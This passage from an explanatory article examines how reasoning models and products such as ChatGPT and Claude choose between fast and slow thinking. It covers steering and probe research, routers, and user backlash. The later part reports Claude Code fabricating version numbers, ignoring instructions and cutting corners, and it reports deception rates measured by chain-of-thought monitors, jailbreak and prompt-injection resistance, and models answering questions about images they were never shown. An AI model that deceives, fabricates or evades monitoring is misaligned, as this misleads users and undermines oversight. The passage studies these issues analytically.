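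An easy problem could produce both a short response and the opening word "To", so the word itself might not cause the short response. To test this, Lin and colleagues made every response begin with "To". Averaged over four benchmarks, one model's responses became 5.4 times shorter and those of a 32-billion-parameter model 3.3 times shorter. On the harder tests, the models kept 60% and 68% of their original accuracy, respectively. The opening word therefore influences the mode, though Lin and colleagues say the reason remains unclear.

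They then looked for the difference between the modes in the activations:

1. The model answered 7,500 training problems in both modes. Lin and colleagues kept the roughly 6,000 pairs in which both answers were correct.
2. They cut each fast answer after its first two steps, and cut the slow answer to the same problem at about the same length.
3. They ran the model on both texts, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one set from the other.
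4. For half of 4,000 pairs they subtracted slow from fast, and for the other half fast from slow. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. This method normally begins by removing the average of the points. If every difference had run the same way, that step would have removed the very thing they wanted.
5. They used the remaining 2,000 pairs to check that the direction separated fast from slow.

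The result is a list of numbers *v* for each layer. To steer the model, a program changes the activations *h* in several late layers at every token:

*h* ← *h* + α × *v*

A positive α pushes toward fast mode and a negative α toward slow mode. The table shows the average change over four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Accuracy at α = 16 | Length at α = 16 | Accuracy at α = −4 | Length at α = −4 |
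|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 7 billion | −11.2 points | −60% | +1.7 points | +21% |
| R1-distilled, 32 billion | −24.9 | −82% | +2.0 | +32% |
| QwQ-32B | −3.4 | −24% | +1.0 | +10% |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.1 | −19% | +1.2 | +8% |

Steering toward fast mode also beat cutting off the reasoning at the same length, by 8 to 11 points on average. The steered models seem to have written complete short solutions, while the cut-off models had only started long ones.

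This is good evidence that the activations along *v* affect how a model reasons, but it does not explain why a question gets one mode or the other. Both texts in each pair answer the same problem, so the subtraction cancels almost everything about the problem. By design, the direction captures the difference between writing quickly and writing slowly and holds no information about which problems need which mode. The same α also has very different effects in different models, so it is not a calibrated scale. Lin and colleagues compared steering against forced early stopping and against adding the word "Wait". A comparison with random directions of the same size, like the one Zhu and colleagues ran on trained models, would have strengthened the evidence.

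Lin and colleagues added a program that decides when a model should slow down. At each token, it measured how far the predictions of the earlier layers differed from the final layer's, and steered the model toward slow mode when the gap was unusually large. Large gaps often came at words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "multiply". On average, accuracy rose by 1.3 points and response length fell by 8.6%. When the 7-billion-parameter model was steered at random, its responses were longer than without steering, so the signal contributed to the shorter responses. A developer could inspect this signal token by token, but it is part of an added rule and does not show how the unmodified model chooses.

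### Do models register difficulty before they start?

If a model chooses its mode based on difficulty, its activations should contain information about difficulty. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a simple formula trained to predict some property from the activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. For contest mathematics, the best probe's ranking of problems had a correlation of 0.88 with a ranking based on how often people solved them. For grade-school problems rated by how often language models solved them, the best correlation was 0.58. The gap may be partly because grade-school problems differ less in difficulty. But difficulty for language models is more relevant to choosing a mode than difficulty for people, because a problem that people find hard may be easy for the model.

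*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe's reading still tracked difficulty after controlling for topic, prompt length and the entropy of the first token, which measures the model's uncertainty about that token. For two of the models, entropy added almost no information about difficulty beyond the probe's reading. An escalation trigger based on entropy may therefore miss information already present in the model.

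Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, went further and argued that models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. They trained a probe to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the activations just before reasoning began. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual number. They then subtracted the average activations for the easiest problems from those for harder ones. Unlike the slow-to-fast direction, this difference depends on the problem. Adding more of it to the activations lengthened the reasoning and removing some shortened it, while the final answers stayed about the same length. These changes worked partly by altering the probability of the marker that closes the reasoning section.

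A newer experiment did not find the same effect. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, trained probes on 497 olympiad-style problems to predict how long a model would reason, and got correlations of 0.77 to 0.79. When they pushed a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction, the readings from probes on later layers changed, but the length of the reasoning did not. They tried only one layer, one strength and one model, and their analysis suggests that difficulty is spread over 20 to 50 directions, so a larger push might have worked. The two teams also used different directions, and the direction that best predicts length need not be one that the model uses to set it.

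*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models plan their effort. Models took exams whose questions shared a limited reasoning budget. They spent more tokens on harder questions, but the correlation between difficulty and tokens was 0.33 in exams of five questions and only 0.11 in exams of 20. They mostly took the questions in the order given, and the points on offer hardly affected how much they wrote. A model that planned its effort would adjust more when the budget was tight, but these models seem to have kept going once they had started a hard question.

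*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes between registering difficulty and deciding how long to deliberate. Many of the same problems are hard for people and models. On a given problem, though, people's successful attempts tend to be longer than their failed ones, while the reverse tends to be true of models. There is strong evidence that models register difficulty, but mixed evidence that this determines how long they deliberate.

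### Self-Route and the limits of a probe

Self-Route turns a probe into a router. He, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Route*, designed it to estimate whether the fast mode will get a question right:

1. The model writes a very brief plan for the question, with no calculations and no answer. On average this takes 67 to 172 tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. The program records the activations *h* at the plan's last token, in one layer. Layers 60% to 80% of the way through the network worked best.
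3. A linear classifier computes *w* · *h* + *b*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. From this the router gets the chance that the fast mode will succeed.
4. If the chance is above a threshold, the question gets fast mode. Otherwise it gets slow mode.

He et al. trained the classifier on about 10,000 questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard for the given model. On test questions, its predictions of whether the fast mode would succeed were correct 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 84% for Qwen2.5-32B and 83% for Qwen3-8B.

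The precision and F1 scores that He and colleagues also report imply that the fast mode solved about 65%, 73% and 76% of the test questions. A classifier that always predicted success would have been right equally often, so the probe's accuracy was about 16, 11 and 7 percentage points above that baseline. The same scores imply that Self-Route would choose fast mode for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions that the fast mode gets wrong.

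With Qwen3-8B, Self-Route's router turned thinking on or off. The system used 54% fewer tokens than constant thinking and lost an average of 1.9 points of accuracy over five benchmarks. The loss on MATH-500 was larger, from 97.0% to 91.4%. Self-Route did about 2 points better on MATH-500 and 5 points better on the 30 AIME problems than a random mix of the two modes with the same average length, but 2 points worse on GPQA.

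Training the classifier only on grade-school problems lowered its accuracy to 70%, 77% and 78%, barely above the baseline. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME then fell from 76.7% to 33.3%, because the router sent many contest problems to the fast mode. The classifier had learned little about the limits of the model's ability.

A successful probe proves that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, but not that the model uses this information or that the researchers have interpreted it correctly. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that told deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy. But each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, so the probe might only have recognized the benchmark. After they removed everything in the activations that the benchmark, the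 number of answer options and the response length could predict, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance level.

That drop shows that the 100% score was uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model lacks distinct kinds of reasoning. The benchmark and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, so removing one necessarily removed the other. The steering test is stronger evidence, because pushing the activations from one kind of reasoning toward another had no significantly greater effect than pushing them in random directions.

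Self-Route's training questions also come from several collections, ranging from school exercises to olympiads, so its classifier could do fairly well by recognizing each collection's style. Ishraq and colleagues found that surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in their probe's readings. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that predict reasoning success from activations don't control for problem difficulty. This matters less for a router than for a theory of the model, since difficulty is useful to know wherever the signal comes from, but it does matter when the questions change. Ishraq and colleagues used their difficulty reading to predict which correct answers would survive a rewording of the problem. The predictions were good on olympiad problems but went in the wrong direction on MATH problems.

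Self-Route partly explains its choice by estimating the chance that the fast mode will answer correctly. A person can understand an estimate such as 40% and check it against results. But the estimate sums thousands of activations that mean nothing to a reader individually, so nobody can look up which part of the question lowered it. The written plan doesn't help much, because the classifier uses the activations at the end of the plan and doesn't evaluate its wording.

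### Topic, wording and length as cues

Routers that choose between whole models are easier to study from outside, because researchers can send them thousands of questions. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* includes a set of tasks so simple that the weaker model should do them as well as the stronger one. One router sent all the simple programming tasks and 98% of the simple arithmetic to the stronger model, but only 45% of the writing requests, so it was evidently responding to the subject. Not every router did this. One of Amazon's commercial routers sent 7% of easy programming problems to its stronger model.

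Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the six commercial routers they tested. Part of the link between benchmark and choice is legitimate, since some benchmarks are harder than others, so they also checked whether harder questions within each benchmark went to stronger models. Scores for the routers' 14 settings ranged from −0.12 to +0.21, where 0 means no relation. A router they built to follow difficulty scored between +0.29 and +0.53.

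They also found that routers used answer length as a cue, which few users would guess. Questions with longer answers tend to be harder, yet in five settings the routers sent them to cheaper models. The usual way of scoring routers encourages this, because a strong model costs little when its answer is short. In one calculation, sending the 20% of questions with the shortest answers to the strong model gave 59.5% accuracy. Sending the hardest 20% instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and cost about 65 times as much. To explain such a choice honestly, a system would have to say that it sent the question to the better model because the answer was going to be short.

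Routers that follow a question's topic or length are fairly predictable to anyone who knows the cue. This helps auditors, but users who think the router has judged how hard their question is will trust it for the wrong reason. Most of the evidence on surface cues comes from these routers. There is less evidence on single models that choose their own mode, and the opening-word experiments are among the most relevant.

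### Does a model's stated reason match its choice?

Some models write a reason before choosing a mode. KAT-V1, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, first writes a short judgment about whether the question needs reasoning, then a marker that turns thinking on or off, and finally its response. The judgment looks like an explanation of the choice.

The initial training examples in *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) give some cause for caution about the model's stated reasons. A vote among several model outputs set the mode for each question, except for 1% of questions, where the mode was random. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a justification for each mode, including the random ones. KAT-V1 thus learned to imitate reasons that had played no part in the original decisions. In use, however, the judgment comes before the marker, so it could still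 influence the mode. One could test this by replacing the judgment on a hard question with one written for an easy question and checking whether the mode changes.

Few studies directly test whether a model's stated reason for thinking is the real one. The nearest evidence is about tool calls. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that could predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. The model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. The result may also apply to systems like Switch-Reasoner, where the model enters slow mode by calling a tool.

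Tan and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA by asking it whether it needed to think and, separately, how confident it was. Each method scored almost three points below random choice. A model that can't tell which questions benefit from thinking is unlikely to explain its choices reliably.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on how well models predict their own behavior. In one, models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and all did only slightly better than chance. In another, models trained to predict their own behavior did better than other models trained to predict that same behavior, which suggests they have some self-knowledge. Models newer than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus may do better.

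### Routers designed to be readable

A designer can avoid explanations made up afterward by making the stated reason part of the decision. *Routesplain* (2025) describes a router for software tasks that first identifies named characteristics of a request, then uses only those characteristics to pick a model. If the router misjudges a characteristic, a person can correct it and the choice changes accordingly, whereas correcting an after-the-fact explanation would not change the choice.

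Topaz, the system in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (2026), scores how well each model's skills match a step of an agent's work and subtracts a penalty for cost. A language model then turns the log of these numbers into a short explanation, for example that a cheaper model won because the step was simple. The explanation is based on the real scores, although the language model could misreport them. A language model also estimates which skills a step needs, and the scores don't show how it reached that estimate, though developers can see and change it.

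*Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) uses text patterns, like those a phrase search would match, as the router's inputs, so anyone can check which patterns a question contains. But these patterns are surface cues. If a question about poetry mentions an equation, the match could send it to the wrong model, although the record would still show which pattern matched.

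## What happened when products chose the mode for their users?

OpenAI's ChatGPT began choosing between fast and slow answers for its users in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude followed in February 2026. Both changes angered many heavy users. OpenAI has since returned most of that choice to users. Claude models still decide how much to think, but Anthropic has raised the default setting that drew many of the complaints.

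### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu that included GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess". Willison points out that many users never changed the default, so they stayed on the year-old GPT-4o and missed the newer reasoning models.

GPT-5 replaced the menu with a router, which OpenAI described in the model's system card. A fast model answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model took the harder ones. The router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needed tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller version of each model.

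OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two signals miss any error that the user doesn't notice. If the fast model had answered "ten cents" to the bat-and-ball question, many of the people who took Frederick's test would have accepted it, and the router would have learned to use fast mode for such questions. Measured correctness can catch the mistake, but only where someone can check the answer.

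GPT-5's launch went badly, partly because of a fault. Altman said the next day that the automatic switching had been down for part of launch day, which made the model seem much less capable. OpenAI soon reported that it had fixed the routing, according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). A founder quoted in the article said, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken."

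But the router was only one of several changes OpenAI made at once. The company also removed older models without warning and cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make. Better routing would not have resolved some complaints, such as a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, in which a user mourned GPT-4o as a source of warmth during anxiety and depression.

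OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying users and added three manual modes, Auto, Fast and Thinking. It also raised the limit on GPT-5 Thinking to 3,000 messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Previously, users mostly had to guess which model the router had chosen for an answer, but now they could check by hovering over the Regenerate button.

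### Why OpenAI took the router away from free users

Shortly after launch, Altman reported that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among paying Plus subscribers. Few Plus subscribers had picked a reasoning model from the old menu, although they could have. The router therefore changed which models people used far more than the menu had, but the figures don't show whether it used reasoning for the questions that needed it.

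The figures also suggest that, across all users, the router moved requests to more expensive models, the opposite of what some users had suspected OpenAI of doing in August. Still, someone who had previously sent every question to o3 may well have received less reasoning than before, so those complaints could be accurate too.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a $5-a-month plan. OpenAI wrote in its release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, that it made the change "to maximize choice". Free users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI told WIRED that, judging by feedback, these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved.

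The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that a source gave WIRED a more specific reason for the change. The source said that reasoning models can take minutes to answer and that the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day. Gizmodo instead interprets the change as a way to save money, assuming that many free users would never check which model they had. The change also stopped the router from sending distressed users' conversations to a reasoning model.

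These explanations are hard to separate because they predict the same choice. The token price in the formula for when thinking is worthwhile represents waiting time for a free user and computing expense for OpenAI. If long reasoning isn't worthwhile for either, both prefer the fast mode, and the decision doesn't show whether waiting time or computing expense mattered more. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, but that fits both explanations, because their fees help pay for reasoning and they may also be more willing to wait for it.

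### How ChatGPT chooses now

Over the next ten months, OpenAI reduced automatic switching for individual paying users as well. In a March 2026 redesign, it moved Auto into a "Configure" menu, according to The Decoder. Under GPT-5.5, it still told users that Instant might switch to Thinking on complex tasks. On August 6, it gave Plus and Pro users a slider to set the amount of thinking themselves and free users a Think button, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes.

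GPT-6 arrived in ordinary ChatGPT conversations on October 7. That month, OpenAI told Plus and Pro users in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that Instant would no longer switch to a higher level for complex requests, and that typing "think harder" would not change the level. In 2025, OpenAI had given a similar phrase as an example of what the router would act on. ChatGPT could still switch automatically for safety.

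As of late November 2026, the choice works like this, according to OpenAI:

- Plus users choose among Instant, Medium and High. Pro, Business and Enterprise users can also choose Extra High and Pro.
- Free and Go users get a fast model and can press Think for a harder question.
- Business users have a setting called "Higher intelligence", which lets ChatGPT add thinking on its own while Instant is selected.
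- Users who reach a thinking limit may find that ChatGPT continues with another model.

OpenAI's help article lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model that free users get, but its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Luna.

A weakness of the slider is that users have to ask for reasoning themselves. When OpenAI's free users had to do so earlier, fewer than 1% did. The Decoder doubts that the slider's five levels will help, since users had largely ignored the model menu too. People who don't realize that a question is hard won't press Think, so those who most need slow mode may be the least likely to ask for it.

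To deal with delay, GPT-6 can also begin an answer while it is still thinking, then add more detail. The sleep coach described earlier divides the work similarly between its Talker and its Reasoner. If people left because they were staring at an empty screen, an early partial answer might keep them without giving up the reasoning, but the first part could turn out to be wrong.

### How Claude decides how much to think

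Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Until then, a developer gave Claude a fixed budget of reasoning tokens. With adaptive thinking, the model assesses each request and decides whether to reason and for how long, including between the steps of an agent's work. There is no separate router. The developer sets an effort level, which Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes as soft guidance:

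| Effort level | How much Claude thinks |
|---|---|
| max | Always, with no constraint on depth |
| xhigh | Always, and deeply |
| high (the default) | Almost always |
| medium | Moderately, and perhaps not at all on simple questions |
| low | As little as possible, and not at all on simple tasks where speed matters |

Claude rarely uses its fast mode at the default level. The automatic choice between thinking and not thinking happens mostly at the medium and low levels.

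Developers can also add "Please think hard before responding" to a message to encourage reasoning, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. Anthropic warns that the result can depend on the exact wording, and advises developers to try a more direct phrase if the first one fails and to measure the effect on their own work. It recommends adjusting the effort level first because the level, unlike the wording, is calibrated.

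In a long conversation, however, changing the effort level can be expensive. Anthropic uses prompt caching, which stores the processing of text the model has already read so that later requests can reuse it at a lower price. The effort level is part of the stored prompt, so changing it makes the stored text unusable. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, and storing it costs at least 1.25 times that price, according to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an independent blog post. For an agent with 100,000 tokens of history, rereading that history from storage costs as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens, while processing and storing it again after a change of effort costs as much as at least 125,000.

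Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep one effort level for a whole conversation and to steer individual turns by adding words to the newest message, which leaves the stored text usable. This is cheaper than changing the effort level but less predictable. The cost of changing levels is also a problem for methods such as ARES, which sets an effort level for every step of an agent's work. With Claude, each change in a long task could cost more than the reasoning it saves.

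### The Claude Code complaints

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, noticed the change in Claude's thinking more than anyone else. By March 2026, many were reporting that Claude Code ignored instructions, took shortcuts and stopped too early. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem.

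On April 23, it published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In force | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly less intelligence in internal tests, with much less delay on most tasks |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful, repetitive work, and probably faster use of customers' limits |
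| An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and usually at most 100 in a final answer | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. It later called this the wrong trade-off. When users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium setting. After April 7 the default was high again, and Opus 4.7 now starts at xhigh.

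The second change was meant to save users money and time. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. RACE drops reasoning only after checking that later actions don't depend on it.

The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, which many users blamed. Some of the strongest evidence for their view came from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. He read five transcripts from a user who had set high effort on every request, so the lower default effort could not have been the cause. Posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, he reported that on turns with no reasoning, Claude had invented a version number for a payment service, the ending of a code identifier and a list of software packages. The turns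 with deep reasoning were correct. While his team investigated, Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking, which restores a fixed budget.

The user tried this and soon posted three more bad sessions, concluding that it was not the answer. Another user replied that it made a huge difference. Cherny's observation also leaves out how many turns without reasoning went well, which would help to interpret it. If Claude skipped reasoning on 300 turns and invented something on three, its error rate would be 1%, and thinking on all 300 might not have been worthwhile. If it skipped reasoning on only six turns and invented something on three, it would be choosing very badly when to think.

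### What the session logs show

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Ben Vanik analyzed the data and posted the original, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), under his GitHub name. It examines 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January 30 to April 1.

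Claude read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and users interrupted it about six times as often per tool call. One would expect these changes in an agent that acts before thinking.

The lower default doesn't explain the timing very well, though. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic changed the default. Vanik's estimate of the length of Claude's reasoning also fell, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. It was about 560 in the first days of March and about 600 after March 12, so the change of default had little visible effect. The caching bug began only a week before the logs end, and the word limit came after that. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*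 describes the symptoms in the logs as closely aligned with Anthropic's three causes, but the bug and the word limit came too late to explain most of those symptoms.

Adaptive thinking arrived at about the right time to explain the change, but so did Opus 4.6, and a new model may simply work differently. The engineers also changed how they worked, going from one to three sessions at once in February to more than five across ten projects by early March. The early period has much less data. Its 6.2% corresponds to about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the later period, and most of the January logs are missing because Claude had deleted them. Claude also wrote the report from the data.

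Starting in early March, Anthropic stopped showing users the text of Claude's reasoning. Cherny said that this changed only the display, and that the analysis had misread it as a cut in reasoning. Vanik had anticipated this problem and estimated the length of the reasoning from its signature, a string of characters attached to each block. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature and the length of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.97. The estimate is reasonable as long as Anthropic did not change how it makes signatures.

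Vanik also sees a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its computers were busy, but this evidence depends on hours with little data. After Anthropic hid the text, the typical signature was 8.8 times as long in the highest hour of the day as in the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. The highest value comes from just 13 blocks, written at about 1 a.m. Without the two listed hours that have 50 blocks or fewer, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

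### Who pays for the thinking?

Users suspected rationing because they knew what heavy use costs. Vanik's team paid $400 for its Claude subscriptions in March, and he estimates that the same usage would have cost $42,121 at per-token prices. When Claude writes fewer tokens, Anthropic saves money on a flat subscription, while a customer who pays by the token keeps the saving. So an automatic choice of mode looks more suspicious on a flat plan, whatever the company's reasons.

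Anthropic denies that it weakens its models to cope with demand, but InfoQ reports that it told Fortune computing power is in short supply across the industry. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had recently suffered outages and tightened its limits at busy times. Cherny said the default was lowered because users had complained that Claude consumed too many tokens. As with ChatGPT's router, the change suited both the company and its customers, at least those who wanted their allowance to last.

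Much of the anger was about not being told of the lower default. Cherny pointed out that a pop-up in Claude Code had announced it, but many users had missed the pop-up or thought it insufficient, and some subscribers to other versions of Claude could not change the default at all. Users told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's response had left them feeling "gaslit", and some canceled their subscriptions. The hidden reasoning made matters worse because users lost the easiest way to check what Anthropic was telling them.

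Claude Code also sends some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and Reddit users quoted by InfoQ said this appears only in the detailed logs. One of them pointed out that someone working alongside the agent can spot a drop in quality, while an automated process may carry the error through several more tasks before anyone notices.

### Preferences are easier to measure than accuracy

The two cases are good evidence that people mostly use the mode they are given. Reasoning spread quickly among ChatGPT users when the router chose it for them, and most Claude Code users stayed at medium effort even after Anthropic showed them a selector. Those who stayed weren't necessarily content with medium, since some may not have known what the setting did and others may have assumed that Anthropic had chosen the best one.

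These cases are also evidence that different users want different things. Free ChatGPT users reportedly drifted away when answers took minutes, while Claude Code users complained when answers came faster and seemed worse. Many Claude Code users leave an agent to work alone for half an hour or more, so a slow turn matters little to them, but a bad edit can take an afternoon to fix. The two companies' current defaults reflect this difference, with a fast mode for casual chat and high effort for programming.

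Users can't easily judge accuracy on individual questions, because each sees one answer, from one mode, and can't know what the other mode would have written. People who complain are also not a random sample, and someone who has read that a model got worse will notice more of its mistakes. Daily visits measure whether people like a product, and a quick wrong answer may keep them coming back. Controlled tests such as Wang and colleagues' comparison of commercial routers can measure accuracy, but they use benchmark questions and miss much of what matters in a long session. Anthropic's internal tests had the same limitation. In those tests, medium effort appeared to lower quality only slightly, and weeks of testing showed no problem with the word limit. The 3% drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line.

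A company could better measure how often the automatic choice of mode was wrong, and in which direction, by answering a small random sample of real requests in both modes and having people or programs score the answers without knowing which mode produced them. The sample would include users who never complained. OpenAI may do something similar to obtain its "measured correctness" signal. Its description of the router gives no error rate, and Anthropic's postmortem gives none for the turns on which Claude chose not to think.

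## What safety risks come from having two modes?

A model may refuse a dangerous request after reasoning about it but comply in fast mode, or the reverse, so passing a safety test in one mode does not show that the other is safe. Fast answers also give people less reasoning to inspect. If a router sends vulnerable users to a particular mode, their safety also depends on the router, which can fail.

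### Different answers to the same request

The most direct comparison is between the same model with thinking on and off. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three sizes of Qwen3 this way on 2,000 harmful requests. Another model, Llama Guard, judged the answers. With thinking on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion one and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion one. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the smallest one about 3% of the time. The paper suggests that reasoning may give a model more chances to justify an unsafe answer, but these figures don't test that explanation.

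In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a user asks Qwen3-4B for a way to buy GameStop shares with borrowed money, multiplying profits tenfold and ignoring the risks. The model refuses with thinking off, but starts working out how to help with thinking on. Such answers are hard to score because the request is reckless but legal, and a clear warning might serve the user better than a refusal.

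The effect may depend on model size. In *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. Mid-sized models became safer: they refused more often, and their harmful answers were harder to act on. This seems to contradict the results for the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, although the two studies scored harm differently. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that Qwen3 can reason at length even with thinking off, so neither study cleanly compares reasoning with no reasoning.

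The table combines scores that OpenAI published for both kinds of model over several releases, taken from *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Each entry is the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The other rows use difficult conversations based on cases that earlier models handled badly, so they overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

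| Test | GPT-5 fast, August | GPT-5 fast, October | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-5.1 fast | GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5.2 fast | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.3 | 85.0 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 95.9 | 87.8 | 97.5 |
| Hate | 74.0 | 80.6 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 92.3 |
| Harassment | 68.3 | 74.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 74.9 | 77.0 | 85.9 |
| Mental health | 25.1 | 94.4 | 46.6 | 88.3 | 68.4 | 99.5 | 91.5 |
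| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 81.2 | 94.5 | 78.5 | 93.8 | 95.5 |

When GPT-5 came out, its thinking model did better than its fast model on 12 of 13 kinds of difficult conversation and tied on the other. The fast model led on 7 of 11 with GPT-5.1, and the thinking model led on 8 of 11 with GPT-5.2. Neither mode was consistently safer across the three releases.

OpenAI expects reasoning to help, because a model that reasons can work through its safety rules before it answers. The August scores fit that view but don't prove it, because the fast and thinking models had different training. The fast model improved greatly in October without becoming a thinking model. GPT-5.1 Instant is harder to compare because it can decide to think before answering, and OpenAI does not separate its scores for answers with and without reasoning.

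The two modes can also differ in how well they resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an agent reads. In OpenAI's test with simulated email, GPT-5.1's fast model resisted 57.5% of attacks and its thinking model 81.1%. GPT-5.2's fast model resisted 99.7% and its thinking model 97.8%. OpenAI warns that it drew the test from data it also used in training, so these scores don't show how the models handle new attacks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in its fast mode. With safeguards on, attacks on its browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never with thinking off, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Without safeguards, the rate with thinking on was 31.5%, so the safeguards mattered far more than the mode.

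The gap between the two modes can be larger for ordinary mistakes. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with detailed scoring guides, GPT-5.2's fast model scored 47.6% and its thinking model scored 63.3%. On the hard version, they scored 17.2% and 42.0%.

Deception is harder to compare between modes, because OpenAI published rates only for its thinking models. It defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and it estimated the rate in real traffic with monitors that read the chain of thought. The estimated rate was 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A fast answer has little or no reasoning to compare with the response, so the same method would miss much of any deception in it.

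Other deception tests need only the final answer and would work on a fast model. In one, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and counted how often the model answered anyway. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. Fast answers inside software often have to follow strict formats, so publishing the same results for a fast model would be useful.

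A fast model may be less dangerous because it is less capable, but that protection is weakening. In August 2025, OpenAI treated only GPT-5's thinking model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards against helping people cause severe harm. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first fast model in that category, and also in the "High" category for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that it also became the default for all ChatGPT users.

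### Less for a monitor to read

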